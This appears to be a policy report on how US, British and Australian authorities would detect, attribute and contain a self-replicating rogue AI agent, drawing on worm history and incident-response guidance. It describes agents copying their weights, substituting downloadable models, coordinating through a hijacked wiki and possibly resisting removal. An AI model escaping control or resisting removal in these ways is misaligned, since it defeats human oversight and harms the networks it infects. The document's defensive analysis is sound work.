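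About two-thirds of the participants were analysts. RAND mostly chose people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than other officials would. The participants also didn't have to give orders that real forces would carry out.

The exercise is good evidence that informed people consider attribution crucial to their choices, but it does not show how likely such an attack is or whether the no-regret measures would work. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Such a run could test whether attribution was the main obstacle.

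#### A simulation that began with a laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held on 8 April 2025. Its participants began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, whereas RAND's players began with an attack and looked for a culprit. The institute's participants then received signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. Some represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign powers, including China, which nobody played in RAND's exercise.

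One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and he doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The institute's account omits the number of participants and their decisions, so it is weaker evidence than RAND's. But it suggests officials could struggle to tell an accident from foreign interference even if they knew which laboratory to ask.

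### The ARTEX intrusions of autumn 2026

ARTEX gave American officials a real attribution problem in autumn 2026. The agents in the known ARTEX campaigns worked for people, unlike those in RAND's second turn. According to iTnews, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

On 13 November the FBI published its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), which blamed "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and did not name a state. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI thought the number in use was probably much higher.

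Even the extent of a known attack was hard to establish. According to the FBI, the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. But iAfrica reports that the attackers only tried to enter that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised. A government deciding how strongly to respond would need to know which number was closer to the truth.

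CISA issued its own alert on 30 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, CISA had responded to many incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not give a figure or name the federal agencies. CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but the attackers used the same techniques and exploited the same weaknesses as before. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, fix the most dangerous flaws first, store logs where intruders cannot alter them, and decide in advance who may order containment.

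This advice resembles the no-regret measures from RAND's exercise, because it helps whether the intruder is a spy, a thief or a rogue agent. CISA could issue it without establishing who was behind each intrusion, but decisions about sanctions or retaliation require a named opponent.

#### The suspected link to China

In early December The New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to enter systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' summary of the report, *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, adds that the CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse open-source intelligence. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, officials and specialists considered the simultaneous intrusions unusual,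 but it was unclear how far the intruders had got.

The government had not publicly confirmed the link. The FBI's November alert did not connect ARTEX to these intrusions or blame China for them, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations "politically motivated disinformation".

The suspicion is plausible, because groups linked to China use ARTEX and Chinese intelligence services have spent years trying to enter US government networks. However, ARTEX alone is weak evidence, since criminals in South Korea used it too. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not confirm the suspicion either, because a different group could have attacked the agencies. The unnamed officials may have had better evidence that they could not publish.

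President Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." He could do so because such spying is routine and nobody had died. After an attack like the one in RAND's scenario, a president would be under far more pressure to name a culprit quickly.

### The November outages

Officials sometimes first have to establish whether there was an intruder. In mid-November 2026, around the time of the FBI's alert, a series of technical failures halted air travel in the United States, interfered with some banking services at JPMorgan Chase and disrupted Microsoft's email. On 17 November the country's top homeland security official had to explain that the outages were not caused by cyberattacks, and blamed ageing computer systems that needed upgrades.

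The next day, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned the administration that AI-enabled threats were outpacing the country's defences. Their warning could be correct even if no attacker had caused the outages. But people who expect AI attacks may mistake an ordinary breakdown for one, and officials who did so might disconnect working systems or accuse another state.

Ruling out an attack also requires evidence. Engineers can often trace a failure to a faulty update or a worn-out component, but an AI agent that damaged a system while pursuing another goal might leave similar traces. If officials accepted the ordinary explanation too soon, a self-replicating AI would have more time to spread.

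### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Participants in all four of RAND's runs considered international cooperation vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a private channel to China before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. It is not clear which incidents would qualify for the channel, who would answer a call or what evidence the two sides would share.

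It is also unclear whether either government has used the channel. The reported exchanges about ARTEX were public, through an embassy spokesman and a television interview, and neither Gulf News nor Republic World mentions the channel in its account of the suspected intrusions.

Such a channel is unlikely to resolve disputes over espionage, because a government accused of spying has good reason to deny it. It could be more useful against a self-replicating AI that neither government wanted on its networks. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent, Beijing would have to persuade Washington that the agent was not a weapon, perhaps by handing over a copy and the laboratory's records. Beijing might hesitate to share these because they could reveal how the laboratory worked and which systems the agent had already entered. Washington might hesitate for the same reasons if the laboratory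 were American.

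## Who takes charge of the response?

The organisation that owns the affected computers takes charge first and, in most incidents, remains in charge. If an incident is serious enough, US agencies divide the government's share of the work under Directive 41. The FBI pursues whoever is responsible, the cybersecurity agency CISA helps protect and repair systems, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The directive gives nobody the job of deciding whether an AI is out of control. President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to advise him on AI, including on how agencies should learn of AI incidents, but it does not run responses.

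### Inside the affected organisation

Suppose the administrator at the water utility has phoned her colleagues and contractors, and none of them recognises the process on her server. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out what she should do next. It is the current guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and it replaced a 2012 guide written when most incidents were narrow in scope and over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

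She first has to decide whether she has an incident. Like Directive 41, the guidance does not require an attacker, and it also counts a breach of the organisation's own security rules as an incident. She can therefore declare an incident and begin the response before she knows whether the process is an AI.

Her monitoring software may not have alerted her. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* explains that standard tools react to unusual volume, unusual speed or known attack patterns, and that an agent can exceed its task without producing any of these. This mainly affects an organisation's own agents, which already have permission to use its systems. An outside agent that copied its own weights onto the network would have to break in and transfer several gigabytes, so ordinary monitoring would have more to detect.

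#### What to preserve

An administrator who instinctively switches off the server erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's current instructions. If the process is not doing immediate harm, responders can disconnect the server from the network and copy its memory and disk before they shut it down.

| Evidence | Where it might be | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, instructions and notes | Working memory and the agent's own files | What the agent was trying to do, and perhaps who told it to |
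| Commands, including those that failed | The scaffolding's records and system logs | What it changed and which other machines it tried |
| Model weights | The disk, or another machine if the model ran remotely | Which published model they match |
| Keys and addresses for a model provider | Configuration files and network logs | Which company could cut the agent off |
| Passwords and access keys | Memory and the agent's files | Which other systems are at risk |

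Much of this will often be missing. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Amazon Web Services (2026) warned that customers lack records of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions, and that evidence nobody collected before an incident does not exist. The warning concerned customers' own AI systems, but a victim has even less control over what records exist of an intruding agent, because it did not set the agent up.

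Investigators may not be able to fill the gaps by running a captured copy. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A copy that did no harm in a laboratory might still have caused harm on the utility's network, where its commands returned different results.

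#### Why the developer must be called

The provider of a hosted model can cut the agent off and check whether the same customer account, or a similar agent, is active elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model can only advise, though its engineers may know the model's weaknesses better than anyone in government.

A victim may have no right to this help. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns companies that their contracts may not require AI vendors to assist an investigation. The water utility is in an even weaker position because it never bought the model and so has no contract with its developer.

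To encourage developers to cooperate, the federal agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including those who were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They should also preserve the model's weights, its logs and a record of the actions its controls rejected.

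Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected that the practices address the laboratories and leave victims exposed. The objection is sound, although Parnes, an executive at a security company, has a commercial interest in victims' needs. The practices specify what a developer should send the utility, but the utility can't enforce them, and they include no guidance for the utility if no developer comes forward.

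#### Why removing one copy proves little

Containment normally begins with disconnecting the infected machine and cancelling any passwords the intruder could have taken. But according to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that an AI agent can work through several tools and connected services, so isolating one computer may leave it active elsewhere.

Even if a deleted process doesn't return, the administrator has to search the rest of the network for other copies, which could come back through the same flaw. A weights file is large, so it is fairly easy to look for. Responders can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and search other machines for a match. But the hash changes if even one number in the file changes, so a copy that the agent had compressed to fit on a smaller machine would not match.

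Deciding when to remove the AI is also difficult. Responders sometimes watch a human intruder quietly until they have found every route into the network and can close them all at once. A self-replicating AI could keep spreading while they watched, but if they removed each copy as soon as they found it, they could lose the evidence that would lead them to the next one. The best choice depends on how fast the AI copies itself, which responders may not know at first.

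Recovery then means rebuilding the machines from clean copies of their software, replacing passwords and fixing the flaw. Under the October practices, developers should also replay an incident against their strengthened controls before restarting an agent, to check that the controls would have caught it. The utility could run a similar test with the recorded commands. It would also have to check its backups, since restoring an infected one would put the agent back on the network.

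### A definition that leaves out deliberate releases

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The AI is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cyber incident, so a rogue agent that breaks into a water utility would cause both.

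This differs considerably from CISA's first exercise on AI incidents, which it held in June 2024 with more than 50 experts. The exercise's working definition, as quoted by SecurityWeek, covered danger to an AI system and to systems it enabled or created, and mainly treated the AI as the target of an attack.

But the new definition excludes any action that an agent's operator or an attacker told it to take. An agent that spread on a criminal's orders would not cause a control incident, however many machines it infected. Responders at the utility could not tell in the first hours whether the agent had been told to spread, because it would leave much the same traces if it hadn't. They would have to treat the intrusion as an ordinary cyber incident until somebody worked out where the agent's instructions came from.

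One of the recommended practices, directly relevant to replication, is for developers to restrict the ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

NIST accepts that its general guidance needs more work. In its report on the May workshop, it warns that response methods designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST is considering guidance in two parts, one on cyber incidents that involve AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, but has not set deadlines for either.

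### From the victim to the White House

The utility can call either the FBI or CISA. Under Directive 41, the first federal agency to learn of an incident must tell the others that need to know. The directive divides the response into four kinds of work.

The FBI leads the "threat response" on behalf of the Justice Department. Its agents collect evidence, look for links with other intrusions and try to identify and stop the intruder. With a self-replicating AI, there might be no suspect to arrest, but someone would still have to trace the copies back to the first one.

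CISA leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems, finding others at risk and passing on technical warnings. It normally needs a private company's consent to work on that company's network. The Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for the water sector, would advise on how a failure at the utility might affect the public.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. It combines what the spy agencies know and identifies what they still need to find out, such as whether a foreign government released the agent. The directive gives this work to the office's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025, the office announced plans to cut back the center.

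The utility remains responsible for its own operations. It has to keep the water safe, switch to manual controls if necessary and tell its customers what is happening. When the victim is a private company, the government usually stays out of this part of the response. When the victim is a federal agency, the agency has to manage the effects on its own services.

#### The coordination group

For a significant cyber incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, and so can the Cyber Response Group, a White House body that coordinates policy on major incidents. Two agencies can also request one. If the coordination group cannot settle a question, it can go to cabinet members and the president.

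The group coordinates its members but does not command them, and each agency keeps its own legal powers. Members can therefore disagree about what to do with an infected server. The FBI may want it left running as evidence, CISA may want it rebuilt, an intelligence agency may want to watch where the agent connects, and the utility may need it back in service by morning. The directive calls for agencies to balance investigation and national security against public safety and a quick return to normal, but it does not rank these aims.

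In December 2020, for example, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA, to respond to the SolarWinds intrusion. When hackers exploited Microsoft's Exchange email servers a few months later, the White House formed a second group and, for the first time, invited private companies to take part. A group dealing with an AI agent could likewise invite the model's developer, but it would have to be careful about what it shared because the developer might also be under investigation.

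#### When the NSA and Cyber Command enter

The NSA joins the response when an intrusion reaches a national security system or when other agencies need foreign intelligence or technical help. Its Super Intelligence Security Center co-wrote the October practices. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, defends the Pentagon's networks and carries out operations against opponents abroad. It can help civilian agencies if they ask, but it would not ordinarily take over the response at an American water utility.

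This division works when an intruder is either at home or abroad. A self-replicating AI could be in both places at once, with copies in a Texan data centre, on a base in Germany and on television boxes in Brazil. The FBI, Cyber Command and a foreign police force might then respond to the same AI under different rules.

### An old plan and a smaller CISA

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in December 2016, explains how agencies should carry out Directive 41. CISA released a draft update for comment in December 2024 but had not issued a final version by the autumn of 2025. Neither the 2016 plan nor the draft contains a procedure for an AI agent that nobody controls.

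The White House recognised the problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on NIST to add AI to existing response doctrine and to the capabilities of response teams. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented the October practices as progress on that recommendation. The practices give developers new advice but do not change how agencies divide the work.

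CISA also has fewer people to carry out its part. Layoffs, resignations and early retirements reduced its staff from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end. When the federal government shut down that October, the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep only about a third of CISA's staff at work. CISA also stopped funding a centre that warned state and local governments about cyber threats.

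We can't tell from the numbers alone how well CISA would respond. The agency helped write the October practices, and in November it reported that it had handled many incidents involving ARTEX, the AI hacking framework. But those victims could ask for help one at a time, whereas a self-replicating AI might infect hundreds of small utilities, schools and hospitals in the same week. Few of them would have their own specialists.

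### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but he has experience making companies disclose bad news.

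According to the Hindustan Times, the three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Under its charter, the Force is to examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

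The Force has 120 days to report to the president. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts them from 15 October, when the members adopted the charter at their first formal meeting, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, they assigned Michael to build a system through which laboratories can warn the government, and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

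Anthropic had itself reported to the government that its agents had filed incomplete visa applications, and the Force had already responded by declaring that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Clayton later said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk.

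Anthropic came forward voluntarily, so the case does not show what the Force could do about a company that stayed silent. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* explains that the administration prefers voluntary measures, such as outside audits and stronger internal controls.

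The critics are right that the Force has shown no legal power of its own to compel a laboratory. But its members run agencies that have such powers, and few companies would want to refuse a joint request from the head of US intelligence, the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission. In an emergency, though, that pressure would work only on a company the government had already identified.

#### Several places to report

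Since the Force began work, the number of federal offices with a role in AI incidents has grown. The October practices advise developers to meet their legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, and then to voluntarily send details of the AI's behaviour to centres at NIST and the NSA. Michael's system would add a route through the Pentagon. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and keeps different prosecutors' AI investigations from interfering with one another, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force focuses on people and companies that misuse AI.

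More reporting routes make it more likely that someone in government will hear of an incident. They also raise the risk that an engineer and a victim will report the same agent to different offices, without either office knowing that the reports are connected.

On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House AI accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps could help a developer notice a rogue agent sooner, but they do not settle who would lead the response after it escaped.

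### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia also divide the work between several bodies, but each has a more visible technical lead within its signals intelligence service.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the intruder | FBI | National Crime Agency, with regional police | Australian Federal Police |
| Technical help for victims | CISA | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
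| Coordinating the government | Cyber Unified Coordination Group | NCSC, or the Cabinet Office in a national emergency | National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| Running the affected service | The victim | The victim | The victim |
| Testing AI models | A centre at NIST | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute |

In Britain, the NCSC usually leads the response to a nationally significant incident and works with the National Crime Agency. For the most serious category, ministers take strategic decisions in COBR, the government's emergency committee, while the NCSC coordinates the technical work. The department responsible for the affected sector deals with the wider effects, so the environment department would handle a water shortage.

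Australia separates the technical response to an incident from the management of its consequences. ASD analyses the intrusion and advises the victim, while the National Cyber Security Coordinator, in the Department of Home Affairs, brings together the agencies and companies that must deal with the disruption. This arrangement depends on the coordinator hearing about an incident promptly, but in the Medicare case she learned of it four days after ASD did.

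### Tasks without an owner

None of the three countries has publicly named an official who can declare that an AI is out of control. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each developer to set its own criteria for recognising and grading a control incident, and leave a common severity score for future work. A developer has the best information, but it has reasons to hesitate, since a declaration could halt its research and frighten its investors. If the agent ran on open weights, there might be no operator to make the decision.

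No agency is clearly responsible for examining a captured model either. Analysts at the FBI, CISA and the NSA know how to reverse-engineer malware, but reading a program's code reveals little about what a large neural network will do. The government staff with the most relevant experience work at CAISI, the NIST centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and at Britain's AI Security Institute.

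Both could run a captured copy in an isolated laboratory, measure how well it breaks into different kinds of system and find the tasks it fails at. If the agent could not get past a particular login check, for example, CISA or the NCSC could tell every utility to turn that check on.

However, neither is an emergency service. They usually study a model over days or weeks with its developer's cooperation, and neither has police powers to seize a copy or make a company explain how it works. Someone would also have to deliver the copy with its scaffolding and notes intact, and the first victim may already have deleted them. A standing agreement with the FBI or the National Crime Agency could cover delivery. Finding enough specialists who can work through the night would be harder, because AI companies employ most of them.

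It is also unclear who would announce that the last copy was gone. The White House wound down its coordination groups for SolarWinds and Exchange in April 2021, once the number of unpatched systems had fallen and victims had received help. Some infected systems may have remained, but the Exchange flaw could not spread by itself, whereas a self-replicating AI could restart the outbreak from one missed machine.

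In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) want the Force to prepare in case ordinary safeguards fail. They expect the argument between AI safety and innovation to continue, and their proposal does not depend on settling it. The Force could start by naming in its report who is responsible for each of these tasks.

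## How can a government stop software that spreads by itself?

Defenders have usually slowed self-spreading software by finding a weakness in its design, such as a web address that every copy contacts. Slowing the spread has sometimes taken only hours, but cleaning the infected machines has taken years, and some outbreaks never completely ended. A self-replicating AI that ran on hijacked computers might have no such weakness, so a government would depend much more on removing copies quickly.

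### What stopped earlier worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm onto the early internet. A jury later convicted him. The worm entered Unix computers through flaws in two common programs and by guessing weak passwords. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but about one time in seven it stayed even if it found one, so machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet, assumes that the share infected at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was typical.

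Programmers at MIT, Berkeley and Purdue analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the emails explaining the fixes. The worm ran only in a computer's working memory, so administrators could remove it by restarting the machine, and it could not return once they had fixed the flaws it exploited. Few if any machines remained infected after several days. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then founded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, because experts had lacked an agreed place to share information.

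The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Each copy calculated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for instructions, so its creators needed to register only one address to send them. Researchers worked out the formula and could calculate the same lists. Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before its creators could register them.

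The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than 100 top-level domains such as .com and .uk. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another. The coalition kept the creators from using most of the domain names, but it could not block these direct updates, and some machines received one in April 2009.

Blocking the domain names Conficker used did not disinfect any machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors botnets, counted about seven million infected internet addresses in late 2009. In 2015, long after its creators had abandoned the botnet, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected. They compared countries and concluded that national clean-up centres had no visible effect.

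WannaCry, a worm that began to spread on 12 May 2017, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier for the flaw the worm used. That afternoon the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm contacted a web address nobody owned. He registered the address for about $10 to count the infections, and found that he had triggered an off switch. Any copy that received an answer from the address stopped before it encrypted files or spread further.

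The registration did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted or protect computers that could not reach the address. Other people soon released versions without the check. In August 2018, one of these versions halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without scanning it first. That December, Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, still recorded contacts from about 630,000 internet addresses in one week. The number of infected machines may have been higher or lower, because several computers can share an address and one computer can use several.

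### Cleaning other people's computers

Many owners never clean an infected device because they do not know it is infected. The US government can sometimes clean it for them, but it needs a court's permission to alter private computers without the owners' consent. Until December 2016, a federal judge could generally approve a search only within his or her own district, one of 94 in the country. A change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now allows one magistrate judge to authorise remote searches across the country. This power applies only to investigations of certain computer crimes in which the damaged computers are in at least five districts.

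The committee that drafted the change had botnets in mind. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* quotes the committee's expectation that investigators would use a single warrant to remotely install software on large numbers of victims' computers. Constitutional limits still apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that investigators must show probable cause and that the warrant must particularly describe the place they will search and what they will seize.

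#### The KV Botnet

The FBI used the rule in December 2023 against the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used the network to disguise its attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates.

The FBI found the infected routers by sending one of the botnet's own commands, which a clean router would ignore. It then sent another command that made the malware delete itself, and blocked the routers' connections to the machines that controlled them. The deletion legally counted as a seizure because the hackers had turned the routers into instruments of crime, even though the owners were innocent.

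The warrant lasted 14 days, covered only routers in the United States and did not allow the FBI to read or copy the owners' data. The agents did not ask for permission to install software, and they left any other malware in place. They had tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router they had found in the botnet. They asked to delay telling the owners for up to 60 days because an earlier announcement could have helped the hackers respond.

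The US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, published in January 2024, put the number of infected routers at "hundreds" and urged owners to replace them because hackers could infect them again. According to a second affidavit from the department, restarting a router would undo the FBI's blocking measures. This preserved owners' right to reverse the government's changes, but it also meant they could remove the protection by accident.

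#### PlugX

The operation against PlugX, malware that Chinese state-backed hackers used to steal information from Windows computers, was larger and took longer. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled the infected machines, according to Courthouse News, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. PlugX contained a command to delete itself, which the French authorities and the FBI could then send.

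The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants to delete PlugX malware from US computers in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation cleaned approximately 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, an average of about 30 a day. PlugX had turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*, but the warrants covered only computers in the United States.

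#### A warrant when there is no suspect

A self-replicating AI could expose a gap in Rule 41. Its botnet provision applies to investigations of a crime that a person commits, such as knowingly sending out a program and intentionally causing damage with it. In the KV Botnet case, the FBI could identify Volt Typhoon as the attacker, but if an agent escaped from a laboratory by accident, investigators might struggle to show probable cause that anybody had intended to damage or break into a computer.

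They would have a stronger case if the evidence suggested that somebody had released the agent deliberately, even if they could not name that person. Otherwise they might have to ask each owner for consent, which would be slow. Congress could close the gap by allowing judges to authorise a clean-up because of the danger to the public, even if nobody had committed a crime.

### How fast removal has to be

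A simple calculation shows why the pace matters. Suppose the number of copies doubles every *T* days, there are plenty of vulnerable machines left, and no machine that responders have cleaned becomes infected again. If there are *N*₀ copies at the start and nobody intervenes, after *t* days there will be

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

This is continuous growth at a rate of ln 2 / *T* per day, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. If responders remove copies at a rate *r* per day, the number shrinks only when

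*r* > ln 2 / *T*

If the number of copies doubles every three days, the threshold removal rate is 0.693 / 3, or about 0.23 per day. This continuous rate is equivalent to removing about 21 per cent of the live copies once a day. For example, 100 copies would grow to 126 in a day, and removing 21 per cent of those would leave about 100.

| Doubling time | Share of live copies to remove each day just to stop growth | Growth after nine days without a response |
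|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 512 times |
| 3 days | 21% | 8 times |
| 7 days | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 30 days | 2% | 1.2 times |

It took nine days for OpenAI's first email about the Medicare intrusion to lead to a warning to the Australian prime minister's office. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast an AI would spread outside a laboratory.

A delay also makes the clean-up longer. Suppose responders face 10,000 copies that double every three days, and have enough staff to remove 30 per cent of the copies each day. The total falls by about 12 per cent a day, so they need about 73 days to get below one copy. If they start nine days later, they face 80,000 copies and need about 90 days. The outbreak therefore ends about 26 days later, even if they can still remove 30 per cent of the copies each day.

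If 10,000 copies were doubling every three days, responders would have to remove about 2,600 on the first day to stop the growth. Past clean-ups were much slower. Conficker infections fell by roughly 0.1% a day, based on counts from 2009 and 2015, and the FBI removed PlugX from an average of about 30 computers a day. The FBI could probably have gone faster in an emergency, because a delete command takes only moments to send and most of the time went on preparation and permissions.

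The assumptions ignore that an outbreak slows once most vulnerable machines have a copy, and that reinfection makes removal less effective, as could happen with a KV Botnet router after its owner restarted it. The formula is also little help against a very fast worm. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds and reached most of its possible victims within ten minutes. An AI that had to transfer several gigabytes to each new machine would spread much more slowly, giving responders a chance to remove copies while the outbreak was still growing.

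### Which methods would work against an AI

When defenders found a remedy by studying one copy of Morris's worm, Conficker or WannaCry, it also worked on the other copies of the same version. The more the copies of a self-replicating AI could change their methods, the weaker this advantage would be. Some of the remedies also work only if the software relies on a central point, such as a control server.

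| Method | Central point it needs | Fixed behaviour it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider cut-off | The company that runs the model | None, if the company can identify the agent's requests |
| Blocking addresses | The addresses that copies contact | Copies keep using addresses that defenders know or can predict |
| Remote removal | Sometimes a control server | Copies obey the same command or leave the same way in |
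| Patching | None | Copies keep using the same flaw |
| Seizing servers | The servers that direct the copies or run their model | Copies cannot move to other servers |

The fastest way to stop an agent that used a hosted model would be for the provider to cut off its access. This might not be enough if the agent had accounts with several companies, which would then need to act together, or if it had already installed a downloadable model as a substitute, as Palisade's Claude and GPT agents did. The substitutes would keep running until somebody removed them.

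#### Blocking addresses

The coalition fighting the Conficker worm could predict where copies would look for orders because every copy used the same formula. An AI agent could instead choose a new meeting place when the old one stopped working, or use an ordinary website that many people need. OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board, and blocking a site like that would also cut off its readers.

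Blocking would be more useful if new copies downloaded their weights from a public site. The site's owner could withdraw the file or watch for unusual downloads, although this would also affect legitimate users of the model. These measures would not stop an agent from copying the weights directly from one infected machine to another.

#### Removing copies remotely

The operations against the KV Botnet and PlugX worked because the malware executed commands that the FBI could learn and send. In 2017 the FBI used the same approach without a central server to seize, when it disrupted Kelihos, a botnet whose machines kept lists of one another and passed orders along. In its *United States v Levashov* application, the FBI asked for permission to distribute altered lists and other messages through the botnet's own channels. The machines accepted these messages because the botnet's author had programmed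 them to do so.

A self-replicating AI might have a similar weakness in its scaffolding. Bailey, the worm researcher, expects most machines in an AI botnet to hold only a small coordination tool, and the FBI could perhaps imitate the commands it accepts. Without such a tool, responders might try planting instructions in text that the agent reads. This has worked on many AI agents, but nobody has shown that it could clear an outbreak, and copies with different notes might react differently.

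An AI with copies on many types of device would be harder to remove, both legally and technically. The FBI could give a precise description of the infected KV Botnet routers because only they answered a command it sent. Without a similar test for the AI, it would be harder to write a warrant that covered the copies but not uninfected computers. Testing a removal tool on each type of device would also take time, and a tool that damaged a hospital's computer could do more harm than the copy it removed.

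The copies might also resist removal. During an operation against another Chinese state-backed botnet in September 2024, somebody tried and failed to stop the clean-up by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. An agent that treated removal as an obstacle to its task might try something similar without human direction.

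#### Patching

Patching works even when there is no central point to shut down and no known culprit, and it protects machines that the AI has not reached. If the AI chose targets at random, patching half of the vulnerable machines would halve its growth rate. A doubling time of three days would become six, and responders would have to remove only 11 per cent of the copies each day, instead of 21, to keep their number from growing. A more capable AI might avoid the patched machines or find another flaw, so the benefit could be smaller.

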